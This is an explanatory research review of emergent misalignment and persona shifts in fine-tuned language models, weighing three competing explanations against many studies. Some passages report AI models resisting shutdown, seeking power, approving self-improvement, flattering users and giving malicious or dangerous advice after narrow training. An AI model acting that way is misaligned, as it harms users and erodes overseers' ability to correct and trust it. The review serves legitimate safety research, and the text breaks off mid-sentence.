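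But the difference nearly disappears on 159 forced-choice questions, which don't need a judge. The right-leaning model picked the left-wing option 23% of the time after academic answers and 27% after friendly ones, while the left-leaning model picked it 84% and 83% of the time. Tone seems to affect how openly the model expresses a view more than which view it picks.

Graham and colleagues also tested the models on OpinionsQA, a benchmark of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from surveys of the American public. They measured how much closer a model's answers were to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans. The gap was 0.047 for the original GPT-4.1, 0.008 after fine-tuning on right-leaning economics and 0.072 after fine-tuning on left-leaning economics. Both shifts were in the expected direction but modest overall. Answers about guns and family life changed a lot, while those about automation,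 misinformation and trust in science hardly changed.

### A second model, and a diluted dataset

Gemma-3 12B, which is thought to be much smaller than GPT-4.1, also shifted in the expected directions after fine-tuning on the economics data, but less than GPT-4.1 did. The judge's average was −0.04 for the right-leaning version and +0.09 for the left-leaning one. The classical-music data, which had been the least clear case in GPT-4.1, produced no significant shift. Longer training and a larger set of added parameters increased the economics effects, so part of the gap between the two models may come from how they were trained.

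Developers rarely fine-tune on only one narrow dataset, so Graham and colleagues also mixed their 200 economics answers with 200 generic ones about programming, productivity and practical tasks. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and remained significantly different from the original on all ten topics. The right-leaning model kept a significant shift on only two, the environment and science. The researchers attribute this difference to GPT-4.1's existing left-wing lean, which right-wing training has to work against.

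Both competing theories are compatible with this result. If the model is estimating who is speaking, programming advice provides little evidence about the speaker's politics, because left-wing and right-wing speakers would give much the same advice. It does favour the ordinary Assistant over an academic economist, which could explain why part of the shift was lost. On the data-similarity view, generic examples weaken whatever constant change the narrow data would otherwise make. But one generic example for each economics answer left half of the leftward shift in place, whereas the traces that Minder and colleagues studied faded greatly with far less dilution.

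### Showing the examples without training on them

Graham and colleagues measured amplification by putting five training examples in GPT-4.1's system prompt and telling it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They repeated this with five random draws of examples. On new economics questions, prompting produced shifts of −0.21 and +0.17, most of the −0.26 and +0.24 that training produced.

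According to the study's summary, prompting shows the direction of the shift on other subjects but not its size. This fits the left-leaning data well, where prompting moved the model by an average of +0.15 over the ten topics and training moved it by +0.21. It doesn't fit the right-leaning data, where the averages were −0.01 for prompting and −0.21 for training. On criminal justice, the right-leaning examples moved the prompted model to the left (+0.07) and the trained model to the right (−0.28). The snob's examples also mostly moved the prompted model to the left, while training on them moved it weakly to the right. Prompting takes little compute, but as a preview of training it can miss a large shift or get its direction wrong.

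The comparison is also uneven, because the prompt contains five examples and the training set contains 200. Someone who thinks models infer a speaker from the examples could argue that five answers are weaker evidence. They might add that GPT-4.1 already leans left, so five left-leaning answers are enough to move it but five right-leaning ones aren't. A fairer test would put all 200 answers, about 30,000 words, in the prompt.

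Adding more examples to a prompt doesn't always help. Berczi and colleagues, who got Llama to adopt the persona of Hitler by prompting it with a handful of biographical facts, tried the same method with the old bird names, German place names and Israeli dishes. Up to 90 examples produced essentially no change of persona. They suggest that prompting works only when the examples point to a coherent character that is common in the pretraining data. This is a problem for the idea that training examples and prompted examples are the same kind of evidence, because if 208 obsolete bird names are ample evidence of a 19th-century speaker in fine-tuning, 90 in a prompt should be too. One possible explanation is that a long list of questions and old names in a single prompt looks like an exercise, which a modern assistant could continue without changing persona, whereas in fine-tuning each name appears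 in its own conversation and nothing suggests an exercise.

The data-similarity view explains the left-leaning results well. In the logit-linear account, training and prompting should push the model in the same direction, and how far it moves depends on how long the training lasts. That account fits the right-leaning data less well, where the prompt barely moved the model.

The bad-traits view explains little about political lean but more about the extreme answers, which Graham and colleagues say prompting isn't enough to produce. They also put insecure code in GPT-4.1's prompt and found no broad misalignment. The average alignment score on the eight standard questions was 94.2 out of 100, compared with 87.8 for a fine-tuned model. They think prompting can't override safety training. If so, the gap between training and prompting may partly measure how much the fine-tuning has weakened safety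 training, which isn't specific to any of the three views.

In their other outside check, the average rates were similar, but some attitudes differed widely. In a separate study, researchers had trained GPT-4.1 to claim to be conscious and then measured 20 attitudes, such as opposition to being shut down. The average rate was 31.5% after training and 27.4% with ten examples in the prompt. But the trained model expressed a desire for more power in 51% of answers, compared with 87% for the prompted model. It expressed approval of AI improving itself in 94%, compared with 50% for the prompted model.

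### German names for cities

Betley and colleagues also found that a model trained on the German names of formerly German cities began to respond as if it were in an earlier Germany. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, repeated this training on Qwen3-14B. In the training data, the user asks for a place related to some number and the assistant replies with a city such as Danzig (now Gdańsk in Poland) or Königsberg (now Kaliningrad in Russia). None of the text is nationalist. They report that the resulting model produces German nationalist text and brings up the history of the empire and the Nazi period without being prompted, and that they confirmed this before using the model for anything else.

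One study tried to make models describe their own acquired behaviour by training a small add-on that keeps the pattern behind the behaviour active while the model answers questions about itself. Without any such add-on, the German-cities model never described the change correctly. With the add-on, an LLM judge counted 13 of 500 self-descriptions as naming a general tendency rather than just the city names, compared with 37 for a rival method. Human or other independent raters accepted only about 30% of the descriptions that the judge had counted as general in this and two similar cases, so the self-descriptions are poor evidence of how strong the shift is.

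A technical problem they ran into is more informative. They normally isolate a behaviour by taking the model's activations on its training prompts and subtracting its activations on ordinary instructions. In this model the subtraction removed much of the signal, apparently because "Germanness" was already present on the ordinary instructions, so they had to take the baseline from the model before fine-tuning. The other two models they had trained to generalise broadly, one on false trivia and one on poisoned fish recipes, didn't have this problem. A constant bias would produce Germanness on every prompt, but so would a change in the model's default speaker.

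We can't tell from Kutsyk and Zieliński's scoring whether this shift is neutral, because it counts any mention of "German culture, nationalism, or imperial- and Nazi-era German history" as a success. A fondness for German culture is neutral, but nationalism about lost territory isn't, at least in this context. The training data is also more suggestive than the bird names. German speakers still say Danzig, but someone writing in English who names only cities that Germany has lost sounds either very old or aggrieved, and nationalism is common among both kinds of people.

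So the case is best described as neutral data with a mixed result, like the model trained on bird names that gave outdated opinions about women. The bad-traits view might explain the nationalism, but it would need a separate explanation for the German culture that came with it. The inferred-speaker view covers both with one explanation. The data-similarity view can also cover both, since the old city names and the nationalism occur in the same books.

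### Goblins in a deployed product

These models were all experimental, but the goblin habit that OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes reached the public. After GPT-5.1 launched, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. Few people would consider either word immoral, but by GPT-5.4 the habit was noticeable enough that users and staff complained.

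The company traced it to the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all replies but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so goblins were nearly 80 times as common in a Nerdy reply as in any other. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the reward meant to encourage the personality scored replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than replies to the same problem that didn't.

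This reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI found that use of the words increased during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. This is evidence that the trait spread from one trained persona to others. The model was a large commercial one, and nobody had chosen the trait for an experiment. The words were much rarer outside the Nerdy setting before the increase, so they remained rare there after it.

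The later history is less useful for deciding between theories. Some of the replies containing goblins ended up in the data for further fine-tuning, which taught the habit directly. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting but used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI found many examples of them in GPT-5.5's training data. A model that copies goblins from ordinary replies it was trained on hasn't generalised. OpenAI also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among the overused words. It retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. Because GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, the company also added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex, its coding product.

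The goblin habit spread to more conversations, but it was a narrower change than the one the bird names produced. OpenAI doesn't report that the model took on the opinions or biography of somebody who likes goblins, so the episode is weak evidence that the model inferred a particular kind of speaker, though it does show how widely a neutral verbal habit can spread.

### Four ethical outlooks

*Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether narrow training can spread one respectable moral outlook rather than another. The researchers first trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. They then wrote four constitutions, which are lists of principles for a model to follow. The consequentialist constitution is based on the outcomes of actions, the deontological one on rules that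 hold regardless of outcomes, the virtue-ethics one on good character, and the "subordinate" one on deference to human authority.

For each constitution, a larger model criticised and rewrote harmful answers according to the principles. Del Pinal and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model on 500 of these rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. In each narrow version, all 500 rewritten answers concerned one kind of harm, either harassment or illegal acts, and the researchers removed examples that overlapped with certain other kinds, such as weapons or misinformation.

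All the narrow models became safer across a general benchmark, including on kinds of harm that the researchers had filtered out. Their responses to statements about ethics also shifted as expected. For instance, the model with narrow consequentialist training agreed with consequentialist statements significantly more than with deontological ones.

A single link between good traits, or between bad ones, could explain why every model became safer. It doesn't explain why the models then differed on whether rules matter more than consequences, because that isn't a difference between virtue and vice. The inferred-speaker view explains this difference better. A reader who saw someone decline to help with theft because of the harm it would cause could guess how that person feels about moral rules.

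The rewritten answers can state their moral reasons openly, however, so a model could learn the vocabulary of consequences and recognise it in the questionnaire. That is a much smaller generalisation than from chickadees to telegraphs, and the data-similarity view can easily explain it.

The four constitutions also differed in how well they spread, and their safety ranking after broad training was not the same as after narrow training. Del Pinal and colleagues think an outlook spreads well if the pretraining data contains a clear, coherent version of it. That agrees with Berczi and colleagues' suggestion about prompted personas, and with Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that models adopted the personas of famous historical figures more readily than those of obscure ones.

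### Models, seeds and questions

In almost every study, the size of the shift clearly depends a lot on the model. Training on the bird names, for instance, affected some models strongly and others hardly at all. However, Ye and colleagues found that most of their automatically generated datasets for 19th-century behaviour had some effect on all five other small models they tried.

Which model shifts more depends on the persona. Berczi and colleagues found that 32 facts about Hitler in the prompt lowered Llama's alignment score to 20–30 out of 100, but GPT-4.1's only to 70–80. With examples based on the Terminator films, GPT-4.1 shifted more. When told that the year was 1984, it gave evil answers about 44% of the time after one example and 70–79% of the time after more, while Llama reached only about 30% after 32 examples.

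The random choices made in training, such as the order of the data, may also matter. These choices are fixed by a number called the seed. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports an experiment with 43 pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds for each. The pretraining seed accounted for 73.6% of the variation in how fine-tuning generalised, and it still mattered among models that predicted text equally well. The study isn't about personas, so its result may not apply here. If it does, two models with the same design and data could respond differently to the bird names by chance, and it would be a mistake to read much into any single model's failure to show the effect.

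Published intervals mostly leave out variation between training runs. Graham and colleagues give intervals that reflect variation between test questions, and they list one fine-tuned GPT-4.1 for each main dataset. When they sampled answers from the right-leaning model again, the shift on criminal justice was −0.28, −0.31 and −0.32, so the measurement is steady. It is unknown how much the result would differ after a second training run on the same data.

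The choice of questions can change the measured shift by more than half. After fine-tuning on the Hitler facts, Llama's alignment score fell by about 39 points on a set of only five questions. When Berczi and colleagues used a broader set of 38, the score fell by about 17 points, from 91 to 74. Many of the added questions concern AI and society, and a model's answers to those don't depend much on whether it has adopted a Hitler persona.

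Scoring can also make shifts appear where there are none. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that a small Qwen model, scored by the usual method, seemed to become misaligned after fine-tuning on several harmless real-world datasets. Reading the answers by hand showed that the method had counted several kinds of response that aren't emergent misalignment. Scoring non-moral shifts has the same problem, as the human check of Gemma's 19th-century answers showed.

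Studies can also miss shifts. Graham and colleagues chose their topics by hand and point out that they could only catch the shifts they thought to look for. A model trained on economics might also have changed its sense of humour or its taste in novels without the study detecting it. And since researchers mostly choose datasets they expect to have side effects, we can't use the published results to estimate what share of ordinary fine-tuning datasets would shift a model in some neutral way.

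## Whether moral and non-moral shifts have the same cause

The old bird names, the economics answers and the goblins show that a broad shift doesn't require bad training data, but they don't rule out that badness plays a special role in emergent misalignment. We would need evidence about malice to know whether it spreads from insecure code in the same way that 19th-century behavior spreads from old bird names.

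One general mechanism might produce every broad shift, including shifts toward malice. Alternatively, there might be two mechanisms, one that links vices to each other and another that produces shifts in era, political views and tastes. A third possibility is that there is one general mechanism, but bad data trigger it more easily than neutral data do, perhaps because models have learned villains well from the many in fiction.

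"Mechanism" can mean the process that changes a model or the internal features that the process acts on, so it's easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. Deleting the shared core that Nadaf found in an untrained model prevented broad misalignment. The core could be part of a special mechanism for vice, or it could be where a general mechanism stores representations of bad speakers, with those of Victorian speakers stored elsewhere. Both explanations would still be possible if someone deleted the core while training a model on bird names and the model still gave 19th-century answers.

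The Persona Hierarchy experiments provide a little evidence about whether the process is the same. Across a set of behaviours that included cheating and goblins, behaviours tended to spread less when the training prompt was further from the default persona, which suggests a single process. But moving the prompt closer to the default made cheating spread completely and goblins hardly any further, so the process may not affect all traits equally.

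The most informative cases are the ones that cross over, in which harmless data make a model malicious.

### Unpopular tastes

*Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025) started from the observation that models that were already misaligned tended to prefer music, art and atmospheres that most people dislike. This held whether the models had been trained on medical disinformation, lies or examples of cheating. They were also much more likely than ordinary models to state a preference at all.

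Woodruff then tested the reverse by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on open-ended questions about taste, answered with unpopular preferences. The model gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the evaluations from the original insecure-code study. The training answers harm no one, and they don't fail the user either, since someone who asks an open question about taste hasn't asked for a popular answer.

A control dataset that expressed popular preferences in the same contexts and just as forcefully caused notably less misalignment. Woodruff also varied how long the answers were and how strongly they expressed the preference. Unpopular tastes caused misalignment even when the model expressed them mildly and explained them at length. The results also held in Qwen2.5-32B. So the unpopularity of the preferences matters, and having opinions doesn't by itself account for the effect.

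The size of the effect is less certain. Evans described it as much smaller than the effect of clearly malicious data, which is hard to reconcile with the 15.9% rate. *Position* (2026), a paper on the need for stronger evidence in research that describes models in human terms, found a lower rate in a separate run, where 5.88% of 918 coherent answers were misaligned. Training on a dataset of scatological preferences gave a rate of 4.52% of 1,039 answers. The paper compares these results with a rate of 4.01% from another study, which trained on misaligned code. Training on data that shows harmless bad taste can therefore cause about as much misalignment as training on some malicious datasets, although the rates come from different models and judges.

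A defender of the bad-traits view could count bad taste as a minor vice, and the observation that Woodruff started from suggests that taste and malice are linked inside these models. But then the cluster contains whatever misaligned models happen to do, and it's no longer clear what "bad" adds. The inferred-speaker view explains this link more naturally. People who volunteer that they love something everyone else hates are often trying to provoke, and they might also praise a dictator. The popular and unpopular versions answer the same kind of question, so distance from the training prompts doesn't explain the difference between them.

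Readers of Woodruff's note on LessWrong proposed two tests that would help answer this question. One was to have the model state its unpopular tastes sheepishly. If the model infers that it is playing a provocateur, embarrassment should reduce the misalignment, because provocateurs aren't embarrassed. The other was to check whether the model had become evil or merely unpopular, since most evil opinions are also unpopular, by asking about views that are unpopular but well meant, such as the view that "follow your passion" is poor career advice. A model that has learned unpopularity should keep that view, while one that has learned evil should recommend following your passion.

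### Answers the model knows to be wrong

Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers to harmless questions can also make it malicious. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on false answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. In trivia, for example, the mildest level places the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and the worst has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. The model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on the mildest maths errors, and to over 60% after training on the worst. In all four domains, the less the model believed the answers before training, the more misaligned it became.

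The absurdity of the false claims could explain some of this, because someone who says the Eiffel Tower is in the sea is probably joking or trolling. A second experiment avoids most of that problem. The researchers took 12 recent news events whose true outcomes the model already accepted, and trained it to assert a false outcome for each. One version of the training data came from a model told to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent account of a world in which the falsehood was true. The researchers removed these prompts before training, leaving only the questions and answers.

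All the trained models asserted the false outcome, but the coherent version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. A truth probe, like the one in the role-playing study, measured how far each model still internally ranked the true outcome above the false one. For the instructed version, the larger this gap, the more misaligned the model tended to be on the standard questions, with a correlation of 0.96.

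This suggests a reason why training on false trivia leads to malice while training on old bird names leads to references to the telegraph. Every answer in the bird data, including "Arctic Yager", would have been correct in the 19th century. There is no consistent world in which the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid and the rest of the false trivia is also true, so the most likely speaker is one who knows better and lies. On this reading, both shifts come from a single mechanism that moves the model toward whatever speaker best explains the data, which is a malicious one when no innocent explanation fits.

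Proponents of the bad-traits view can reasonably reply that lying is a vice even when the subject is sport. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured eight traits in the activations of their fine-tuned models, and dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism rose most, which is roughly what we would expect from a dark core. The data were harmless but not morally neutral, so the gap between the data and these traits is smaller than it first seems.

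The result is hard to explain with a simple version of the data-similarity view, because the two versions of each false event use the same question templates at similar lengths, so the distance from training prompts to test prompts should be about the same for both. However, the answers differ enough in wording that a classifier that only counts words can tell them apart, and a supporter of the view could look for the cause in that difference.

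### The model that took itself for Hitler

Fine-tuning on true, harmless biographical facts led a model to identify as Hitler. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the model also names Hitler's mother and talks about reclaiming territory for Germany.

A link between vices can't explain how this shift begins, because a fondness for Wagner isn't a vice. The model has to connect the facts to Hitler before any malice can appear. The similar effect with US presidents shows that this step doesn't depend on the person being a villain. This is the clearest support for a general mechanism that can produce malice as one of its outputs, and it supports the inferred-speaker view most. The data-similarity view can also explain it, since many weak associations with one man could add up, as the tiny scores do in logit-linear selection.

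A vice cluster might still have an effect after the model has identified Hitler. His cruelty could raise every other bad trait, including ones unrelated to him. If so, the model should start to write insecure code or recommend dangerous doses of medicine. If it is only imitating Hitler, it should give monstrous answers about Poland but still write fairly normal Python code.

A result from Berczi and colleagues weakly supports the second outcome. After training on the Hitler facts, Llama's alignment score fell less than half as far on their broader set of questions as on the original five. The broader set added many questions about AI and society. A general rise in malice ought to affect those too, since models trained on insecure code often produce statements that AI should rule over people. This is only modest evidence, because the broader set might be harder to answer badly for other reasons.

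None of this shows that training on insecure code changes a model in the same way. The Hitler data identify a particular person, which insecure code does not. A model could have a general tendency to take on identities implied by its training data, and also a more direct tendency to generalize from one vice to another.

### Whether bad data have a head start

The third possibility is that one mechanism causes both shifts but responds more readily to bad data. This is the hardest to test because almost nobody has trained the same model on bad and neutral datasets of the same size and format, then measured both shifts in the same way.

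*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* compares broad misalignment with narrow misalignment, so it does not show whether bad data produce broad shifts more easily than neutral data. To show that they do, someone would have to find that the broad solution has a smaller advantage over the narrow one when the trait is neutral, for example when a model learns to behave like a Victorian in general or only when discussing birds.

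Rough comparisons give mixed evidence on whether harmful data causes broad shifts more easily than non-moral data. Training on the bird names had no significant effect on Qwen3-8B in the original study, but when Sturgeon and colleagues trained the same model on harmful data, it gave misaligned answers 10% of the time. The size of the datasets could explain this difference, since there are only 208 bird names and the harmful dataset had thousands of examples. But Graham and colleagues shifted GPT-4.1 on all ten of their political topics by training it on just 200 economics answers, while GPT-4o still gave mostly aligned answers after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code.

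Woodruff's control comes closest to a matched comparison. Training on popular preferences caused less misalignment, but the test questions measured only misalignment. The training might also have made GPT-4.1 broadly more conventional, with safer opinions about politics, holidays and careers, and the test would not have detected it.

### Dangerous advice and flattery

If moral and non-moral shifts have different causes, they might respond differently to changes in how a developer trains the model. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, by Mukherjee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (November 2026), tested such changes on two traits, giving unsafe advice and sycophancy (uncritical agreement with whatever the user believes). The five models tested had 7 to 14 billion parameters and included Falcon Mamba, which doesn't use the transformer design behind most language models.

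They described the relation between behaviour in the trained domain and behaviour elsewhere with a straight line:

probit(*p*ₒᵤₜ) = *α* + *β* × probit(*p*ᵢₙ)

Here *p*ᵢₙ is the rate of the behaviour in the trained domain and *p*ₒᵤₜ is the rate in another domain. The probit of a rate is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. It is 0 for 50%, about 1.28 for 90% and about −1.28 for 10%. The slope *β* measures how fast the behaviour rises in the other domain as the model learns the trained behaviour better.

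The slope depends on which layers training changes. For models trained on dangerous medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself questions, it was 0.63 when the researchers updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. If *α* were −1 in both cases (an invented figure) and the model gave dangerous medical advice 90% of the time, the right-hand side would be −1 + 0.63 × 1.28 = −0.19 with early layers, which converts to a rate of about 42% on do-it-yourself questions. With late layers, it would be −1 + 0.37 × 1.28 = −0.53, or about 30%.

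With these numbers, late layers have an advantage only when the rate in the trained domain is above 50%, because the two lines meet there. This fits the researchers' claim that training late layers reduces the spread once the model has learned the behaviour well. The late-layer slope was lower in all ten pairs of domains they tested for unsafe advice, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models.

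Sycophancy, by contrast, was about as frequent in new domains as in the trained one, whichever layers the researchers trained. For example, a model that flattered users 90% of the time about law did so about 90% of the time about finance. The researchers suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily.

This could point to more than one mechanism, since a single process that spreads every trait in the same way should presumably respond in the same way to the choice of layers. But the data-similarity view could also explain the contrast without a second mechanism. In the published sycophancy examples, a user gives a name and then states a mistaken belief, such as that you can lower your own insulin dose without seeing a doctor. If the test prompts follow this pattern too, a question about finance looks much like one about law, and a model only needs to learn to agree whenever somebody says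 "I believe", whereas unsafe advice has no such fixed cue.

A trait's location in the model doesn't explain the layer effect either. When the researchers added a direction for unsafe advice to Qwen2.5-14B without training, the direction worked best in the middle layers, and the slope had no consistent trend with depth.

Flattery and dangerous advice are both faults, so finding that they have different mechanisms wouldn't show that moral and non-moral shifts do. The study didn't test a neutral trait. An obvious next step would be to train only the last three layers on the old bird names. If the model still used those names but mostly stopped mentioning telegraphs, the shift to an earlier era would resemble unsafe advice in this respect.

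### A worse cast or the wrong actor

A model that gives more bad answers may have changed in either of two ways. Every role it plays could have become somewhat worse, or it could be playing a bad role more often. Call these corruption and miscasting. The overall rate of a behaviour is a sum over the roles *r* that the model might play:

*P*(behaviour | prompt) = Σ *P*(*r* | prompt) × *P*(behaviour | *r*, prompt)

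Miscasting changes how often the model plays each character, and corruption changes how often a character answers badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model plays its ordinary assistant 99% of the time and a villain 1% of the time, and that the assistant answers badly 0.1% of the time and the villain 80%. Overall, the model answers badly about 0.9% of the time. That rate rises to about 16% if training raises the villain's share to 20%, or if training leaves the shares alone but makes the assistant answer badly 15% of the time, so researchers can't distinguish the two cases by asking the usual misalignment questions.

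Prompting the fine-tuned model to play a specific role, such as a conscientious nurse, can distinguish between two explanations. If fine-tuning changed only which character the model plays by default, the nurse should be as careful as before, because the prompt specifies the character. If fine-tuning made all the model's characters worse, the nurse will be careless too.

The self-descriptions that Weckauff and colleagues collected suggest that emergent misalignment may arise in two ways. In the models that called themselves misaligned, a villainous character seems to have replaced the assistant. The harmful models that called themselves aligned look more like an assistant that has itself become harmful. If so, emergent misalignment may have more than one cause, regardless of whether it shares any with the neutral shifts.

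The same distinction applies to shifts in era. Someone could ask the bird-name model to play a present-day airline pilot. If the shift is miscasting, the pilot should talk about jets, because the model plays a Victorian only when the prompt doesn't assign a role. If it is corruption, 19th-century ideas should appear in the pilot's answers too, and perhaps in those of a medieval monk, who would start to mention railways.

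The views can be compared by asking a model that has shifted toward an earlier era to play a pilot. The inferred-speaker view is mostly about which character the model plays, so it predicts a modern pilot. In the simplest form of the data-similarity view, a constant push in the activations would affect every role equally and produce a pilot who uses a telegraph. The bad-traits view makes no prediction about eras.

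Experiments with harmless data give indirect evidence for both outcomes. The version of the Hitler experiment with a formatting instruction is a clear case of a role appearing when cued. Mentions of goblins, by contrast, appeared in personalities where there had never been a reason to mention them. That resembles corruption, although a change in the use of one word is much smaller than a change in outlook.

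### Blurred characters

Harmful training may also damage a model's ability to play characters at all. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models answer a questionnaire about moral values as each of 100 people. Every model answered each question ten times per person, on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers compared the original models with versions trained on insecure code and versions trained on secure code.

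Fine-tuning on insecure code made the characters cruder: in GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%. Averaged over the four models, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and new distributions of answers was 2.03 bits after insecure code and 0.57 bits after secure code, where zero means the distributions are identical. The characters also contradicted themselves more often. In GPT-4o, the same character's repeated answers to the same question differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with none in the original model and two after secure code.

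The benign controls show that harmful training data explains only part of the non-moral shifts. Fine-tuning on secure code also raised GPT-4o's share of extreme answers, to 48%. A score for how consistently a character repeats its answers fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning on code of any kind. In two Qwen models, good medical advice lowered the score by 26%, while three harmful advice datasets lowered it by 38–47%. A general loss of ability probably isn't the cause, because no model got detectably worse on a broad knowledge test, and GPT-4o still followed the response format perfectly when asked to look up numbers in a table.

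After fine-tuning on insecure code, the spread between characters' average answers grew by a mean of 70%. If every character had turned into the same villain, the spread should have shrunk. The characters stayed different from each other but became caricatures. This pattern doesn't fit miscasting, and it doesn't quite fit the corruption described above. The activations for 1,000 personas varied along fewer independent directions in the insecure-code version of Qwen3-235B than in the original or the secure-code version.

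Costa and Vicente present the blurring as accompanying a change of persona. The blurring would be a reason to think that harmful data have an additional effect, but neither benign control was meant to produce a broad shift, since secure code and good medical advice train the model to behave as it already does. Distinguishing the three possibilities requires a comparison with neutral data that do change the persona, such as the bird names or the country-music answers. If those also turned 100 characters into caricatures, the blurring would come from any large change of persona, not from the harmfulness of the data.

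### Belief or performance

Moral and non-moral shifts might also differ in whether they change what a model represents as true. A model that says the latest invention is the telegraph may represent that as true, or it may be performing while its internal representation of the facts stays the same. The most direct evidence comes from a June 2026 role-playing study by Sturgeon and colleagues, which found that models playing historical figures mostly perform, whereas emergently misaligned models partly change what they represent as true.

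The study also tried Open Character Training, a third and deeper method. The researchers wrote a short description of a character's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer answers in that character over its ordinary ones, and then trained it on the character's reflections about itself. They used the same truth probe and challenges as before, and also checked whether the model reasoned from a false claim when answering a later question. These results are for Llama 3.3 70B.

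| Training | Rise of false claims on the probe | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because the first two cover false beliefs of a character's own time, while the probe figure for emergent misalignment covers denials of atrocities and praise for those responsible, which moved more than any other kind of claim. Still, the misaligned Llama stood by its misaligned falsehoods more often than by ordinary truths (56% against 35%). Extra training doesn't explain the gap between the misaligned models and the characters, because characters trained with the same recipe and number of examples still fell short.

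The middle row weakens the case for two mechanisms, one that changes roles and one that changes beliefs, because there a harmless character from the past went well beyond performance. After Open Character Training, the model was also 37.5 percentage points more likely than before to deny facts that only a modern person would know. How deeply a persona affects the model therefore depends partly on how the developer trains it, and the distinction between belief and performance doesn't neatly match the one between moral and non-moral shifts.

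In *Knowingly Wrong*, the models that kept believing the truth became the most misaligned, whereas here misalignment goes together with a change in what the model represents as true. These findings don't contradict each other, because they concern different claims. A model trained to lie about a news event could still represent the event's true outcome but, having taken on a liar's outlook, come to represent some atrocity denials as closer to true. Nobody has measured both effects in the same model.

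The role-playing study can't show how training on the bird names affects a model, because all its historical personas came from explicit instructions, biographical facts or in-character answers. Studies of training on the bird names have scored only what models write. For example, a model that was only playing a role well would meet the criteria of the judge that Ye and colleagues used. There seems to be no published test of whether a model that starts answering as if from another era after narrow training represents its new claims as true.

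The closest study, *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (De Bernardis, 2026), concerns astronomy. De Bernardis fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on pre-Copernican texts, including Ptolemy and Aristotle, after filtering out references to a moving Earth. The model then completed sentences such as one about why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. A judge gave each completion two labels, one for its explanatory frame (celestial spheres and epicycles, or orbits) and one for whether it placed the Earth or the Sun at the centre.

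Training made the old frame much more common. Within each frame, the mix of positions stayed about the same, so the model put the Earth at the centre more often mainly because it talked like a medieval astronomer more often. In the terms used above, training changed the casting but not the role. The original model could already write such passages. These results fit the inferred-speaker view, or at least a version in which the model infers a kind of text.

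But De Bernardis trained and tested the model largely on the same subject, used prompts written in an old-fashioned style, and looked only at the model's output. A direct test would run a truth probe on the bird-name model, using claims that were true in 1880, such as "the United States has 38 states", and, for comparison, claims that were false then too. If the probe's scores for the 1880 claims rose about as little as they do when a model plays Darwin, the shift would be a performance, unlike emergent misalignment. If they rose as much as the scores for atrocity denials did, one of the better arguments for a separate moral mechanism would fail.

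## Which view predicts side effects before training

All three views can explain most of the known shifts after the fact. Predicting what a new dataset will do is a harder test, and AI companies have a practical use for such predictions. Ye and colleagues note that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset about business skills that turned out, after the model's release, to have made it more dishonest. Until recently, researchers had only dozens of known examples to test predictions on, each made by hand or found by accident.

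### A collection of surprising datasets

In November 2026, Ye and colleagues at the research lab Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, released 6,575 small fine-tuning datasets with surprising side effects. Each has about 150 exchanges and makes a model show one of eight behaviours. Four are dangerous: recommending self-harm, treating drinking and driving as normal, threatening the user, and resisting shutdown. The others are losing composure when criticised, answering as if in the 19th century, pushing academic careers, and siding with a more advanced alien civilisation against humanity.

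A surprising dataset must produce the behaviour, look natural and mislead a reader. To measure the first, which they call elicitation, the team fine-tunes a model, asks it 75 to 96 test questions and averages an LLM judge's scores. The average must exceed the top of the 95% interval for the same model before fine-tuning. For naturalness, a judge compares datasets in pairs and picks the one that looks more like real training data, and these comparisons give each dataset a chess-style rating. Surprise depends on how badly strong models guess the side effect from the data. In one version of this test, three OpenAI models each choose from the eight behaviours, and in another, Claude Opus 4.8 makes up to four guesses without a list of options.

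These aims conflict because the easiest way to teach a behaviour is to demonstrate it, and a reader would notice the demonstration. Even so, all three OpenAI models chose the wrong behaviour for 20% of the collection.

### How the search works

The team used four methods to find candidates. One is an evolutionary search, which works on short written descriptions of datasets, not on the datasets themselves. A search for one behaviour starts with 200 descriptions. A language model writes half of them to produce the behaviour indirectly, and the other half on everyday subjects such as household budgeting, without knowing what the behaviour is. Another model turns each description into three datasets. The team then fine-tunes Qwen3-1.7B, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, on each dataset and computes the description's fitness:

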